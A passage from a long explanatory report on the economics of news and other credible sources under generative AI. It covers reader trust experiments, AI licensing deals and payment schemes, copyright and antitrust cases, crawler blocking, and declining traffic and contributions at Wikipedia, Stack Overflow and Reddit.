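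The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and reduced trust in every news source the survey asked about. The 2025 paper put the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations, but by July 2026 Campante and colleagues had lowered the estimate to 0.05. Under the revised estimate, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about 0.02 from an average of 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

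Yet among the roughly 6,000 participants whose behaviour on the newspaper's website the researchers could follow, those who had taken the AI version of the quiz made about 2.5% more visits a day than the others over the next three days. The effect then faded, and after the first five days it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, people who had taken the three-question AI quiz were 1.2 percentage points more likely to still subscribe, and about a third fewer had cancelled. Few people in either group cancelled, so the difference amounts to only about 37 subscribers. With the margin of error, it could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues calculate that the extra retention would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

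These results fit a simple model in the paper. In the model, readers want accurate information and AI makes every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit how much its own reliability falls. Readers then trust the newspaper less than before but prefer it more strongly to the alternatives. If *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s readers had responded as Akerlof's buyers do, they would have valued the newspaper less and become more likely to cancel.

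The evidence only partly supports reputation theory. The AI quiz changed the average amount readers said they would pay by less than half a percent, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 1.5%. But the premium can still grow if subscribers stay longer, because each one then brings in more future income at the same price, and the publisher would lose that income if it were caught cheating.

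The experiment has other limits. It covered one highly respected newspaper and mostly people who already paid for it. The increase in visits came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no measurable change. A local paper with few subscribers, or an unknown new outlet, may gain nothing from the same fear. The quiz also used images, and a reader who fails to recognise a fake photograph may not worry about a fabricated council report, which has no strange hands or blurred street signs to look for.

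The effect of a single reminder may also differ from that of years of exposure to fakes. In a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026, Campante and colleagues found no significant difference in concern or trust between the two groups. By then people may have worried about AI whichever quiz they had taken, since average concern was 5.4 out of a maximum of 6. A second trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), ran in autumn 2025 with a planned sample of about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. It used AI videos and included a group that received no email, but the registry gives no results.

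### Whether labels help readers choose

Labels could in principle solve Akerlof's problem by telling readers which articles AI wrote. Readers do not seem to notice this on their own. Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, asked 1,601 people in Spain and Britain to rate fake news stories in June 2023. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between stories written by ChatGPT and stories written by people, and AI systems have since become much better at writing.

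Publishers may lose readers if they explain their use of AI in detail. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed people political and lifestyle news with no label, a one-line label or a detailed account of how AI had contributed. Only the detailed account reduced trust and the number of people who chose to subscribe. Both disclosures made people more likely to check the sources. The experiment had 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of the one-line label.

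If that result holds more widely, publishers have a reason to say little or nothing about their use of AI, however carefully they use it. Of 200 newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues' detector flagged for AI use, 193 did not disclose it. Readers also can't learn from a label what they most need to know, whether a reporter gathered the facts and who will correct any errors. The *Plain Dealer* tells readers that its staff have reviewed each AI-drafted article, but its AI desk still drew criticism from across the industry.

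## Whether AI companies pay for the information they use

AI companies already pay some publishers, so the argument's fifth premise, that no other income fills the gap, depends partly on how much they pay and to whom. By December 2026, the news deals with published figures were together worth less than $200 million a year, and more than half of that went to News Corp.

### Training, retrieval and display

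Publishers sell AI companies permission to do three different things. Their bargaining position depends on what they can still withhold.

- *Training.* The company copies an archive and uses it to adjust a model. The model keeps what it has learned even if the publisher later refuses access, and few archives are large enough to matter much on their own. The *New York Times* found that its articles made up 1.2% of a reconstruction of the data behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, according to the Tow Center. A publisher's main weapon here is a lawsuit.
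- *Retrieval.* An answer engine has to fetch pages again for new questions, so a publisher can cut off the supply at any time, at least from crawlers that obey its instructions.
- *Display.* The service shows a quotation or a summary under the publisher's name. Copyright protects the publisher's wording, and a familiar name may make an answer more convincing, but the service can usually paraphrase instead.

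Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, says they are becoming less likely to cover training, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to pricing retrieval separately from training, because a model could not write an answer without its earlier training on publishers' work. That is a reasonable argument about what publishers are owed, but it will not raise the price much unless a court agrees, since the companies already have the trained models.

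### What one source is worth

Unlike Facebook, a company that sells up-to-date answers cannot say it does not need news. An answer engine can report the result of last night's council vote only if somebody was there, because no archive contains it. The Tow Center found that technology companies had accordingly stopped claiming that they did not need news and started claiming that they did not need to get permission or pay for it.

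An AI company can need news in general without needing any particular newspaper. Suppose that answers about one town bring the company $10,000 a month in subscriptions and advertising, and that a local newspaper spends $3,000 a month on reporting. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the paper's income depends on how much the company would lose without the paper's reporting.

| Situation | Company's loss without a deal | Payment |
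|---|---|---|
| The newspaper is the only source | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| A free rival supplies 90% of the value | $1,000 | $500 |
| A free rival supplies all of it | $0 | $0 |
| Two equal newspapers bargain as one | $10,000 | $5,000 between them |

Only the newspaper without a rival covers its costs, although the reporting is equally useful to the AI company in every row. A rival doesn't need to employ a reporter, because it can rewrite the story using the same facts. If the rewrite appears an hour after the original and a tenth of the questions come within that hour, the original is worth at most $1,000 to the AI company.

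CNN sued the answer engine Perplexity in May 2026 over its use of CNN's work, and a Perplexity spokesperson replied, "You can't copyright facts," according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026). That argument doesn't apply to copied wording, but because facts can't be copyrighted, a publisher's work can be useful to an AI company without the company having to pay for it.

Sources that are hard to replace are more likely to be paid. Anthropic had long argued that it could train on published work without paying. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that the company's first payment to a news publisher went to the Associated Press, around the American midterm elections. The AP counts votes nationwide on election night, which very few organisations can do.

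### What Australia and Canada raised

Two governments have tried to make platforms pay for news. Australia's bargaining code of 2021 lets the government order a platform to negotiate with publishers. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses one side's offer. The government did not have to use this power, because the threat persuaded Google and Facebook to sign deals, though Facebook first blocked news in Australia for about a week. Rod Sims, who led the regulator that designed the code, valued the deals at more than A$200 million a year. In 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals. The government then proposed a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

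Canada's Online News Act of 2023 raised less than the C$329 million a year that the country's Parliamentary Budget Officer had forecast from Google and Meta together. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Meta owed nothing because it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

Meta seems to have lost little by this. Early traffic estimates showed no clear fall in Canadians' use of Facebook. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that a year later news outlets had lost 85% of their likes, comments and shares on Facebook and Instagram. Local outlets that had relied on Facebook had few other ways to reach readers.

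Even Australia's result, about US$5.50 per inhabitant a year, would replace only a small part of what American newspapers lost. The same amount per head in the United States would be about $1.9 billion a year, or 5% of the $39.7 billion fall in annual advertising revenue since 2005. Canada's amount per head would come to about $600 million, or less than 2%.

A company that runs an answer engine would find it harder than Facebook to do without news, but it could still refuse to carry a small country's news if the price were too high. It could also look for the facts in foreign reports, government pages or sites the law did not cover.

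### Licensing deals with published sums

Most contracts are confidential. Journalists have reported annual values for only a few of the largest, and Press Gazette has collected most of those values. The figure for Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and *Politico*, comes from a 2024 Nieman Lab article.

| Publisher and AI company | Reported annual payment |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | Over $50 million |
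| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | About $10 million |

These deals add up to about $135 million a year. Perplexity has also set aside $42.5 million for publishers whose work people use through its web browser, according to CJR. If it paid all of that out in one year, the total would be about $178 million, less than 0.5% of newspapers' lost advertising revenue. Some of the money goes to publications in Britain, Germany and Australia.

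The undisclosed deals cannot change the comparison much. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly offered most news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. If each of the 99 deals on Kelly's list paid $5 million a year, the total would be about $500 million. Even if each paid as much as Amazon pays the *Times*, the total would be $2.5 billion, or 6% of the loss.

AI did not cause that loss, however, and the payments are larger relative to the damage AI may be doing now. American newspapers would lose $380 million a year if AI Overviews took 8% of their visits, and the known payments equal nearly half of that. But the payments go to different publishers, so a local paper that loses visits gets nothing from News Corp's contracts.

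Publishers that have deals with AI companies receive small amounts relative to their revenue. The *Times* gets just under 1% of its revenue from Amazon, and the magazine publisher Future told investors that its OpenAI deal was "not financially material". Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that People Inc., which owns *People* and Investopedia, earned $102.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 from a group of businesses that includes licensing, up 24%, while its display advertising revenue fell 1% to $150.5 million. But the group also includes events, sponsorships and advertising on social networks, so the figures do not show how much AI companies contributed.

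Large deals may be getting rarer. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) quotes a publishing executive who said talks had nearly stopped and a consultant who considers the market effectively closed. But a month later, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the publisher of *Vogue* and the *New Yorker* had a new multi-year contract.

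### Payment per crawl and per answer

Smaller publishers may have a better chance of being paid through automatic systems, because nobody has to negotiate a contract with each of them. TollBit, which more than 7,000 sites use, lets a publisher charge a crawler for each page it reads. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, introduced a similar system in 2025. In July 2026, Cloudflare switched to paying publishers only when their work contributes to an answer.

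Paying per use instead of per crawl moves risk from the AI company to the publisher. Research cited by Pachal found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers. At one cent per crawl, a publisher earns $10 when ChatGPT retrieves 1,000 of its pages. If only 150 of those pages count as used, the publisher needs about 6.7 cents for each to earn the same. Pachal adds that uncited pages can still shape an answer, so under payment per use, publishers aren't paid for some of the pages that contribute.

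Data brokers, which crawl the web and sell the text to AI developers, set a low reference price. One of them, Exa, charges $1 for 1,000 full pages. Publishers generally receive none of that fee, and even the whole dollar would replace only 3% to 11% of the estimated $9 to $31 they earn from advertising per thousand page views. One crawled page can support many answers, so the price per answer can be even lower.

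Other companies share revenue with publishers. Perplexity promised them part of the advertising revenue from answers that mention their work, and ProRata, a smaller company, pays them half of what its answers bring in. Suppose an answer earns two cents and draws equally on four sources. At a 50% share, each source gets a quarter of a cent, or $2.50 per thousand answers.

Yahoo has become the first customer of a collective licence that takes account of how an AI product uses each source. Deck (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that publishers can earn more when a product displays or credits an article than when it uses the article to check a fact. Credible publishers could therefore be paid least for establishing facts, the part of their work that costs them the most.

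### Google's two pilots

One of Google's two payment schemes is its News AI pilot, which includes about 400 publishers, among them the *Washington Post*, CNN and the *Financial Times* (Abu-Fadel, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, 2026). Google pays them to deliver their work and let it develop new AI features (MediaPost, *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot*, 2026). It has not published how much it pays.

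The other scheme pays for contributions to AI answers and had roughly 100 participants in September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google decides whether a page has contributed "significantly" to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or its chatbot Gemini. The publisher then sees a monthly payment on its Google dashboard, but not how Google calculated it. Small and medium-sized publishers have shown more interest than large ones, and critics suspect that Google mainly wants something to show in court.

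Abu-Fadel (2026) found in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that payments vary widely and are hard to predict. A newspaper therefore cannot rely on them to hire a reporter. It also cannot check the payment, because Google selects the page, measures its contribution and sets the price. In the British advertising audit, PwC could at least compare the buyer's records with the seller's.

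### Who gets nothing

Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in smaller languages are almost absent from the licensing market, according to Brookings. Former Google executive Madhav Chinnappa observes that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher in each country, usually the largest (Reuters Institute, *When it comes to AI companies*). The town example suggests why. A company that already has one good account of national news gains little from a second. A local paper may have no rival, but so few people ask about its town that negotiating a contract could cost more than the answers earn.

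Licensing also pays the owners of articles, who are seldom the people who reported them. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI* argues that payments between corporations benefit individual journalists only indirectly. Most of these deals are not known to require the owner to spend the money on reporting. Axios is an exception, since OpenAI's funding helped it open newsrooms in four more cities.

Licensing deals do not protect publishers' traffic for long either. AI users initially clicked more often on links to publishers with them, but Brookings reports that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, after click rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

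### Copyright cases over training

American courts have not yet decided whether AI companies may train on newspapers without paying. The companies argue that this is fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on how much a use changes the original and how much it harms the original's market.

The first major rulings, in 2025, differed. A court in Delaware held that Ross Intelligence could not copy summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing research tool, and Ross appealed. In California, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement compensated authors and publishers for past copying but did not give them continuing income.

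Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour, largely because the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence of harm. But he thought AI could harm the market for a book by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copied it. Alsup had rejected this theory, called market dilution, which closely matches publishers' complaint about cheap machine-written articles.

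The most important news case is the lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a decision on fair use in early November 2026. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government supports the companies' fair use defence and told the judge that training should not expose developers to broad liability. The publishers have asked the judge to reject that defence. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that newly unsealed material about paywalls could strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks.

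A victory could be worth far more than any existing licence. American law sets minimum damages of $750 for each eligible infringed work in an ordinary case, or $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. The total could be much lower, because courts may count a whole newspaper issue as one work and some articles may not qualify. A defeat would remove much of the pressure on AI companies to pay for archives.

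Neither result would settle what an AI company owes when its answer engine uses the facts in a new article. American publishers' case against the AI company Cohere comes closer, because the publishers object to summaries that replace their articles as well as to copied text. They have won an early ruling, according to Press Gazette, but the court has not decided the case.

Some lawsuits end in commercial deals, like the 2026 settlement between OpenAI and *Folha*, a Brazilian newspaper that had sued it in 2025. Suing is expensive, though, and an AI company has less reason to settle with a small paper whose work it can easily replace.

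### Competition law and the right to opt out

Publishers have also argued that Google abuses its power over search by requiring them to supply material for AI answers if they want to appear in ordinary results. Penske Media, which owns *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg sued on these grounds. On September 30, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both antitrust cases, saying the companies' claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). He also rejected a proposed class action by newspapers in Arkansas.

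Mehta dismissed the claims without rejecting the idea that Overviews hurt publishers. Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, attributes the dismissal to a gap between concerns about monopoly power and what federal law covers. Experiments like Agarwal and Sen's now supply the kind of evidence Mehta had found missing a year earlier, but better evidence of harm does not make the harm illegal.

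Under pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, Google now lets publishers there keep their pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving ordinary search. Many British publishers have done so, according to MediaCat's *Study*, and Google plans to extend the controls to other countries after testing them in Britain. The British rules don't give publishers a way to charge for their work. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns for publishers, called the rules a first step.

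The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI answers without paying publishers fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. Such cases have no legal deadline and often take years. A study for the European Parliament recommends going further, with a licence set by law and fees set by a regulator.

### What happened when publishers blocked AI crawlers

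Publishers could refuse some AI crawlers without a new law. Any website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt, although obeying the file is voluntary. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC, *People* and ESPN, between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the American launch of AI Overviews in May 2024.

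About 75% of the sites blocked at least one OpenAI crawler, mostly from mid-2023 onward. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites did, as did fewer than 10% of large online shops. Shops wanted AI services to mention their products, whereas publishers worried about giving away what they sell.

The sites began blocking at different times, so Zhao and Berman compared each one with sites that had not yet blocked or never did. If a site's weekly visits fell from 10 million to 9.5 million while visits to comparable sites rose from 10 million to 10.2 million, blocking would have reduced its visits by about 7%. Zhao and Berman found a drop close to that over the first six weeks.

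| Source of traffic data | Estimated change in visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, human visitors only | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore figures come from a panel of American households, so missing bot traffic cannot explain a fall in them. They are also the least certain figures, because the main estimate is compatible with no loss and another statistical method gave a fall of only about 2%.

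Several checks support the result. Traffic was not already falling faster at the sites that were about to block, and recent losses did not predict which sites would block. When Zhao and Berman assigned made-up blocking dates to the sites, the effect disappeared. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 made no other changes to the file at the time, and the other five made only minor ones.

They suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers that blocked AI crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting those publishers' sites directly. This explanation is less convincing because OpenAI's main crawler, GPTBot, collected pages for training, and blocking it could not remove articles from a model that OpenAI had already trained. Blocking could affect chatbots that searched the web sooner, but few people reached news sites through them at the time. With only 30 sites, and six that never blocked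 the crawlers, some of the fall may be due to chance or to news events that affected the two groups differently.

The effect also seems to have been temporary or limited to large publishers. After about 20 weeks it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Among sites ranked 101st to 500th, visits did not fall measurably after blocking. These results therefore don't show that a local newspaper would lose 7% of its readers by blocking.

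Zhao and Berman also found no sign that publishers had responded to ChatGPT by producing large amounts of cheap text. The number of text pages fell moderately, while the number of images grew. Compared with large retail sites, news sites added about 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more advertising and tracking technology. The interactive features may be harder for a chatbot to copy, but the extra advertising is more likely an attempt to earn more from each visitor.

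Publishers advertised fewer jobs of all kinds after the pandemic boom, but vacancies for writers and editors fell more slowly than others, so their share rose. Vacancies do not show how many people are employed, since a newsroom can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Still, at these large publishers, ChatGPT's first 18 months did not produce the cuts in editorial work that many people had expected. The study ended before AI Overviews could have had any effect.

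### Refusing alone and refusing together

Opting out of AI Overviews can hurt a publisher because Google can still write the answer from someone else's page, which is a simpler explanation than the one Zhao and Berman suggest. Suppose a newspaper would get 1,000 clicks from search without Overviews and gets 600 with them, about 50 of which come from links inside the Overviews. If it withdraws alone, the Overviews remain and it gets about 550 clicks. But if every useful source withdraws and Google can no longer write the answers, the newspaper gets 1,000.

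Each publisher therefore loses by leaving first, even if all would gain by leaving together. Agarwal and Sen similarly argue that opting out gives publishers control over their work but does not bring back the readers lost to AI answers. They also worry that Google may eventually rank sites lower in ordinary results if those sites stay out of its AI answers.

Joint refusal would change the price as well as the traffic, as it does in the town example when the two newspapers bargain as one. But it works only if the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere, and a single site that rewrites the members' stories and stays open to crawlers could supply most of those facts. Crawlers can also ignore a refusal. Pachal reports that one trial account at the *Financial Times* tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses.

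Publishers also have different interests. An American media group's attempt to form a coalition to negotiate AI licences collapsed over "conflicting business incentives", as CJR recounted in 2024. The group's own magazine company then signed with OpenAI. A large publisher that can get $50 million alone has little reason to share its bargaining power with hundreds of local papers. Competitors who agree to boycott a customer may also break antitrust law in the United States. Australia's code addressed this kind of risk by giving publishers permission to bargain together.

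Cooperation has grown since then. SPUR, a publishers' coalition, gained more than 40 new members in October 2026, including the *New York Times*, the news agency AFP and *The Economist* (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). It sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, which is a much weaker step than a boycott.

Jointly refusing to let AI companies use their work might be most effective for publishers in a small language. Denmark's publishers negotiate through one organisation, and if they all withheld their work, an AI company would find little other original reporting in Danish. However, an AI company also has fewer customers to lose in a small language. The Danish organisation says OpenAI declined to negotiate seriously or take part in government mediation, and it announced in February 2026 that it was taking OpenAI to court.

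### The case for and against compulsory payment

Under a compulsory licence, publishers would not have to organise a boycott. Brookings favours a system in which the law sets the rates, publishers can opt out and negotiate their own deals, and local and independent outlets are included from the start. Such a system would pay for reporting whether or not a rival outlet offers something similar, which private bargaining fails to do.

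Such a licence might require payment for facts, which copyright deliberately leaves free. Newspapers also benefit from that freedom when they report what rivals have discovered. A rule that made AI companies pay to repeat the result of a council vote would be hard to limit to them. A narrower rule could cover only pages copied by machines, but an AI company could then look for the same facts on pages outside the scheme.

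Someone would also have to decide who gets paid. If about 43% of the pages ChatGPT cites are AI-generated, as one study found, a flat fee per citation would send about 43% of the money to those pages and make cheap text more profitable. A government could restrict payments to approved news organisations, but it would then have power over publishers who are supposed to scrutinise it. Canada distributes much of Google's money according to how many journalists each outlet employs, which reduces the incentive to produce cheap text but does not remove the government's power over publishers.

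Large fees could also protect the largest AI companies from competition, because a new company would have to pay fees that Google can easily afford. Publishers would then have a financial interest in Google's success. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could leave publishers heavily dependent on Google, and would not replace the subscribers and direct relationships they gain when people visit their sites.

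## Trustworthy sources that are not funded like newspapers

Payments from AI companies can replace income that a publisher loses when people stop visiting its site. Many credible sources never had that income, because governments, libraries or donors fund their work, or volunteers do it. How much AI threatens such a source depends on how its work is funded and whether an AI answer can replace a visit.

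| Source | What pays for the work | Can an answer replace the visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Health, reference and review sites | Advertising and sales commissions | Usually |
| Wikipedia | Donations and unpaid editors | For most facts |
| Stack Overflow | Company revenue and unpaid answers | Usually |
| Reddit | Advertising, data sales and unpaid posts | For facts, less so for discussion |
| Scholarly journals | Libraries, research funders and unpaid reviewers | For the finding, not the full evidence |
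| Official statistics | Governments | For a single figure |
| Public broadcasters | Licence fees, taxes and donations | For news, not for most programmes |

Someone who looks up the symptoms of shingles may find a page on WebMD, an American health site that sells advertising, and a similar page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). If an AI answer replaces a visit to either site, WebMD loses advertising revenue, but the NHS loses no income.

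### Health, reference and review sites

Explanatory sites funded by advertising are in much the same position as newspapers, and Google answers more of their readers' questions. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11,500 queries in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Google showed an AI Overview for 95% of complex questions that asked for an explanation, but only 17% of short product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy".

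Review sites often earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. If an AI answer names the washing machine that a site tested and rated best, a shopper can buy it without using the site's link, and the site earns nothing from the sale.

Subscriptions offer little protection if people were paying for the answer itself. Chegg, which sold students worked solutions to homework problems, cut 45% of its staff in October 2025 and blamed AI and falling traffic from Google. The public probably lost little credible content in that case, because AI can now solve most textbook problems, though it cannot do physical work such as testing a washing machine.

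Medical information goes out of date more slowly than news, so a page on shingles can stay useful for years after a site stops paying doctors to revise it. But readers may take a long time to notice that nobody is checking the page.

### Wikipedia's readers, donors and editors

Wikipedia carries no advertising and relies on donations and mostly volunteer editors, as the Pew Research Center notes. Nearly all of its donors and editors start as readers. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that runs the site, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that 1.5 billion people read it each month, about 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit. That is about one donor for every 195 readers and one editor for every 5,500.

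Page views of Wikipedia by people fell by 8% in 2025 and by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper for Wikimedia's Swiss chapter. The 12.4 billion views in May 2026 were the fewest in any month since the current records began in 2015. Google's AI Overviews explain part of the decline, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that they reduced search visits to the English edition by about 5%. Chatbots and young people's preference for video probably explain some of the rest.

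Estimates of Wikipedia's dependence on Google vary widely. The Foundation says that nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google, while Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search accounted for 36% of human traffic in 2025, down from 48% in 2022. The two figures may count different things, since someone who arrives from Google and then follows three links makes four page views, only one of which comes from search. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, reports that the Foundation expects the decline to continue and aims to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

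Donations have not fallen with traffic so far. The Signpost (2025) reported that the Foundation had record revenue in the year to June 2025. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, sent it €10.7 million in 2025, up from €9.7 million. If the number of readers fell by 11.7%, the Foundation could keep the same number of donors by persuading 0.58% of readers to give instead of 0.51%. That seems achievable, especially since it can email past donors, but more insistent appeals can annoy readers. A British appeal in December 2026 mentioned rising hardware costs and drew criticism because the Foundation has $328 million in assets, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026).

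The Foundation also sells companies a data service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free under its licence, so customers pay for speed and reliability rather than permission. The service brought in $8.3 million in revenue in 2024–25, up 148% in a year, and made a profit of $3.9 million. It had 13 commercial customers. In January 2026 the Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, but *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that the Foundation did not disclose the terms.

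The service brought in only 4% of the Foundation's revenue, which implies a total of about $207 million. If the Foundation's other revenue fell by 10%, the service would have to earn more than three times as much to fill the gap, even if its own costs didn't rise. The Foundation's rules would allow that, because they cap the service at 30% of total revenue.

AI companies also increase Wikipedia's costs. Bots account for about 35% of its traffic but 65% of the traffic that uses the most resources, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. Human readers mostly visit popular articles, which the Foundation can store on servers near them, but crawlers also request millions of obscure pages that it has to fetch from its main data centres.

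But money from donors or AI companies does not pay anyone to write articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers as well as fewer donors. If the ratio stayed at one editor for every 5,500 readers, losing 100 million monthly readers would mean losing about 18,000 editors. But the ratio might change, because people who want one quick fact are the most likely to accept an AI answer and probably the least likely to become editors.

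*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Lyu and colleagues, provides the best evidence that AI affects editing. Two of its authors, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, are among the three researchers behind the knowledge-collapse model. The paper compares articles that closely resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that do not. After ChatGPT's launch, views fell more for the similar articles, at least among popular, recently created ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence that editing fell as weaker. We would expect this if readers leave first and editors follow slowly, but also if most editors do not care how many people read a page.

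*Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011), by Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu, suggests that many editors care about having an audience. After China's government blocked Wikipedia in 2005, contributors to the Chinese edition who lived elsewhere and could still edit reduced their contributions by 43% on average. The block took away fellow editors as well as readers, so it was a harsher shock than AI answers. People who read Wikipedia's facts in an AI answer are still an audience of a kind, though editors cannot see them.

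Wikipedia is also vulnerable to the decline of newspapers because its rules require editors to cite published sources. If no reporter covers a county board, even many volunteers cannot write a reliable article about it.

### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow, the public forum for programmers, shows how quickly volunteers can leave. Its users write questions and answers without pay, and other users vote on which answers work. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, estimates that activity on the site fell by a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared the site with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful.

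*The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (2024), by Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, also found fewer questions on Stack Overflow and estimated that daily visits fell by about 12%. It found no decline in Reddit's developer communities and suggested that social ties kept people there. Burtch and colleagues found that mainly newer users left Stack Overflow, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. If experienced users left too, AI did more than remove beginners' repetitive questions.

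These early estimates are uncertain. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites also captures the effects of anything else that happened only at Stack Overflow. Activity there had been falling for years before ChatGPT, and many users complained about unfriendly moderation. Xue and colleagues, whom they also cite, put the average decline at 14%, but an earlier version of their study had estimated 2.6%.

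New questions on Stack Overflow fell from more than 200,000 a month at the site's peak in 2014 to fewer than 5,000 in December 2025, according to the site's public data. AI probably did not cause all of that decline, but no other explanation accounts for how quickly questions fell after 2022.

The company that owns Stack Overflow has survived by selling businesses a private version of its software and, in 2024, signing deals to supply its archive to Google and OpenAI. Newspapers that lost their advertising had to lay off reporters, whereas Stack Overflow lost its unpaid contributors even as it found new income. The archive will lose value as programming languages change and few people add to it.

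Programmers may not miss Stack Overflow much, because an AI system can check many of its own coding answers by running the code, without a human expert. It has no similar test for a claim about a pension fund or a drug's side effects, so Stack Overflow's decline is weak evidence about whether AI could replace the people who check such claims.

### Reddit's growing discussions

On Reddit, by contrast, comments increased after Google's AI Overviews arrived. Zhang and colleagues followed about 105,000 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They compared adult communities, which Google lists in ordinary search results but does not cite in Overviews, with the others. After Google extended Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% and the number of commenters by 12.4%, relative to the adult ones. The number of new posts did not change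 significantly.

Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities where people share experiences and opinions as in those that deal mainly with facts. People may want to read the whole discussion when they ask what it is like to live in Paris, but not when they ask for the capital of France. But when Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, the extra gain in experience-based communities disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for commenters. Reddit's benefit may therefore depend on AI answers staying short.

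Ibrahim and Zaki studied the earlier effect of ChatGPT and found no decline in requests for help. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. The share of AI-written posts rose two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities, too little to hide the declines that earlier studies had reported.

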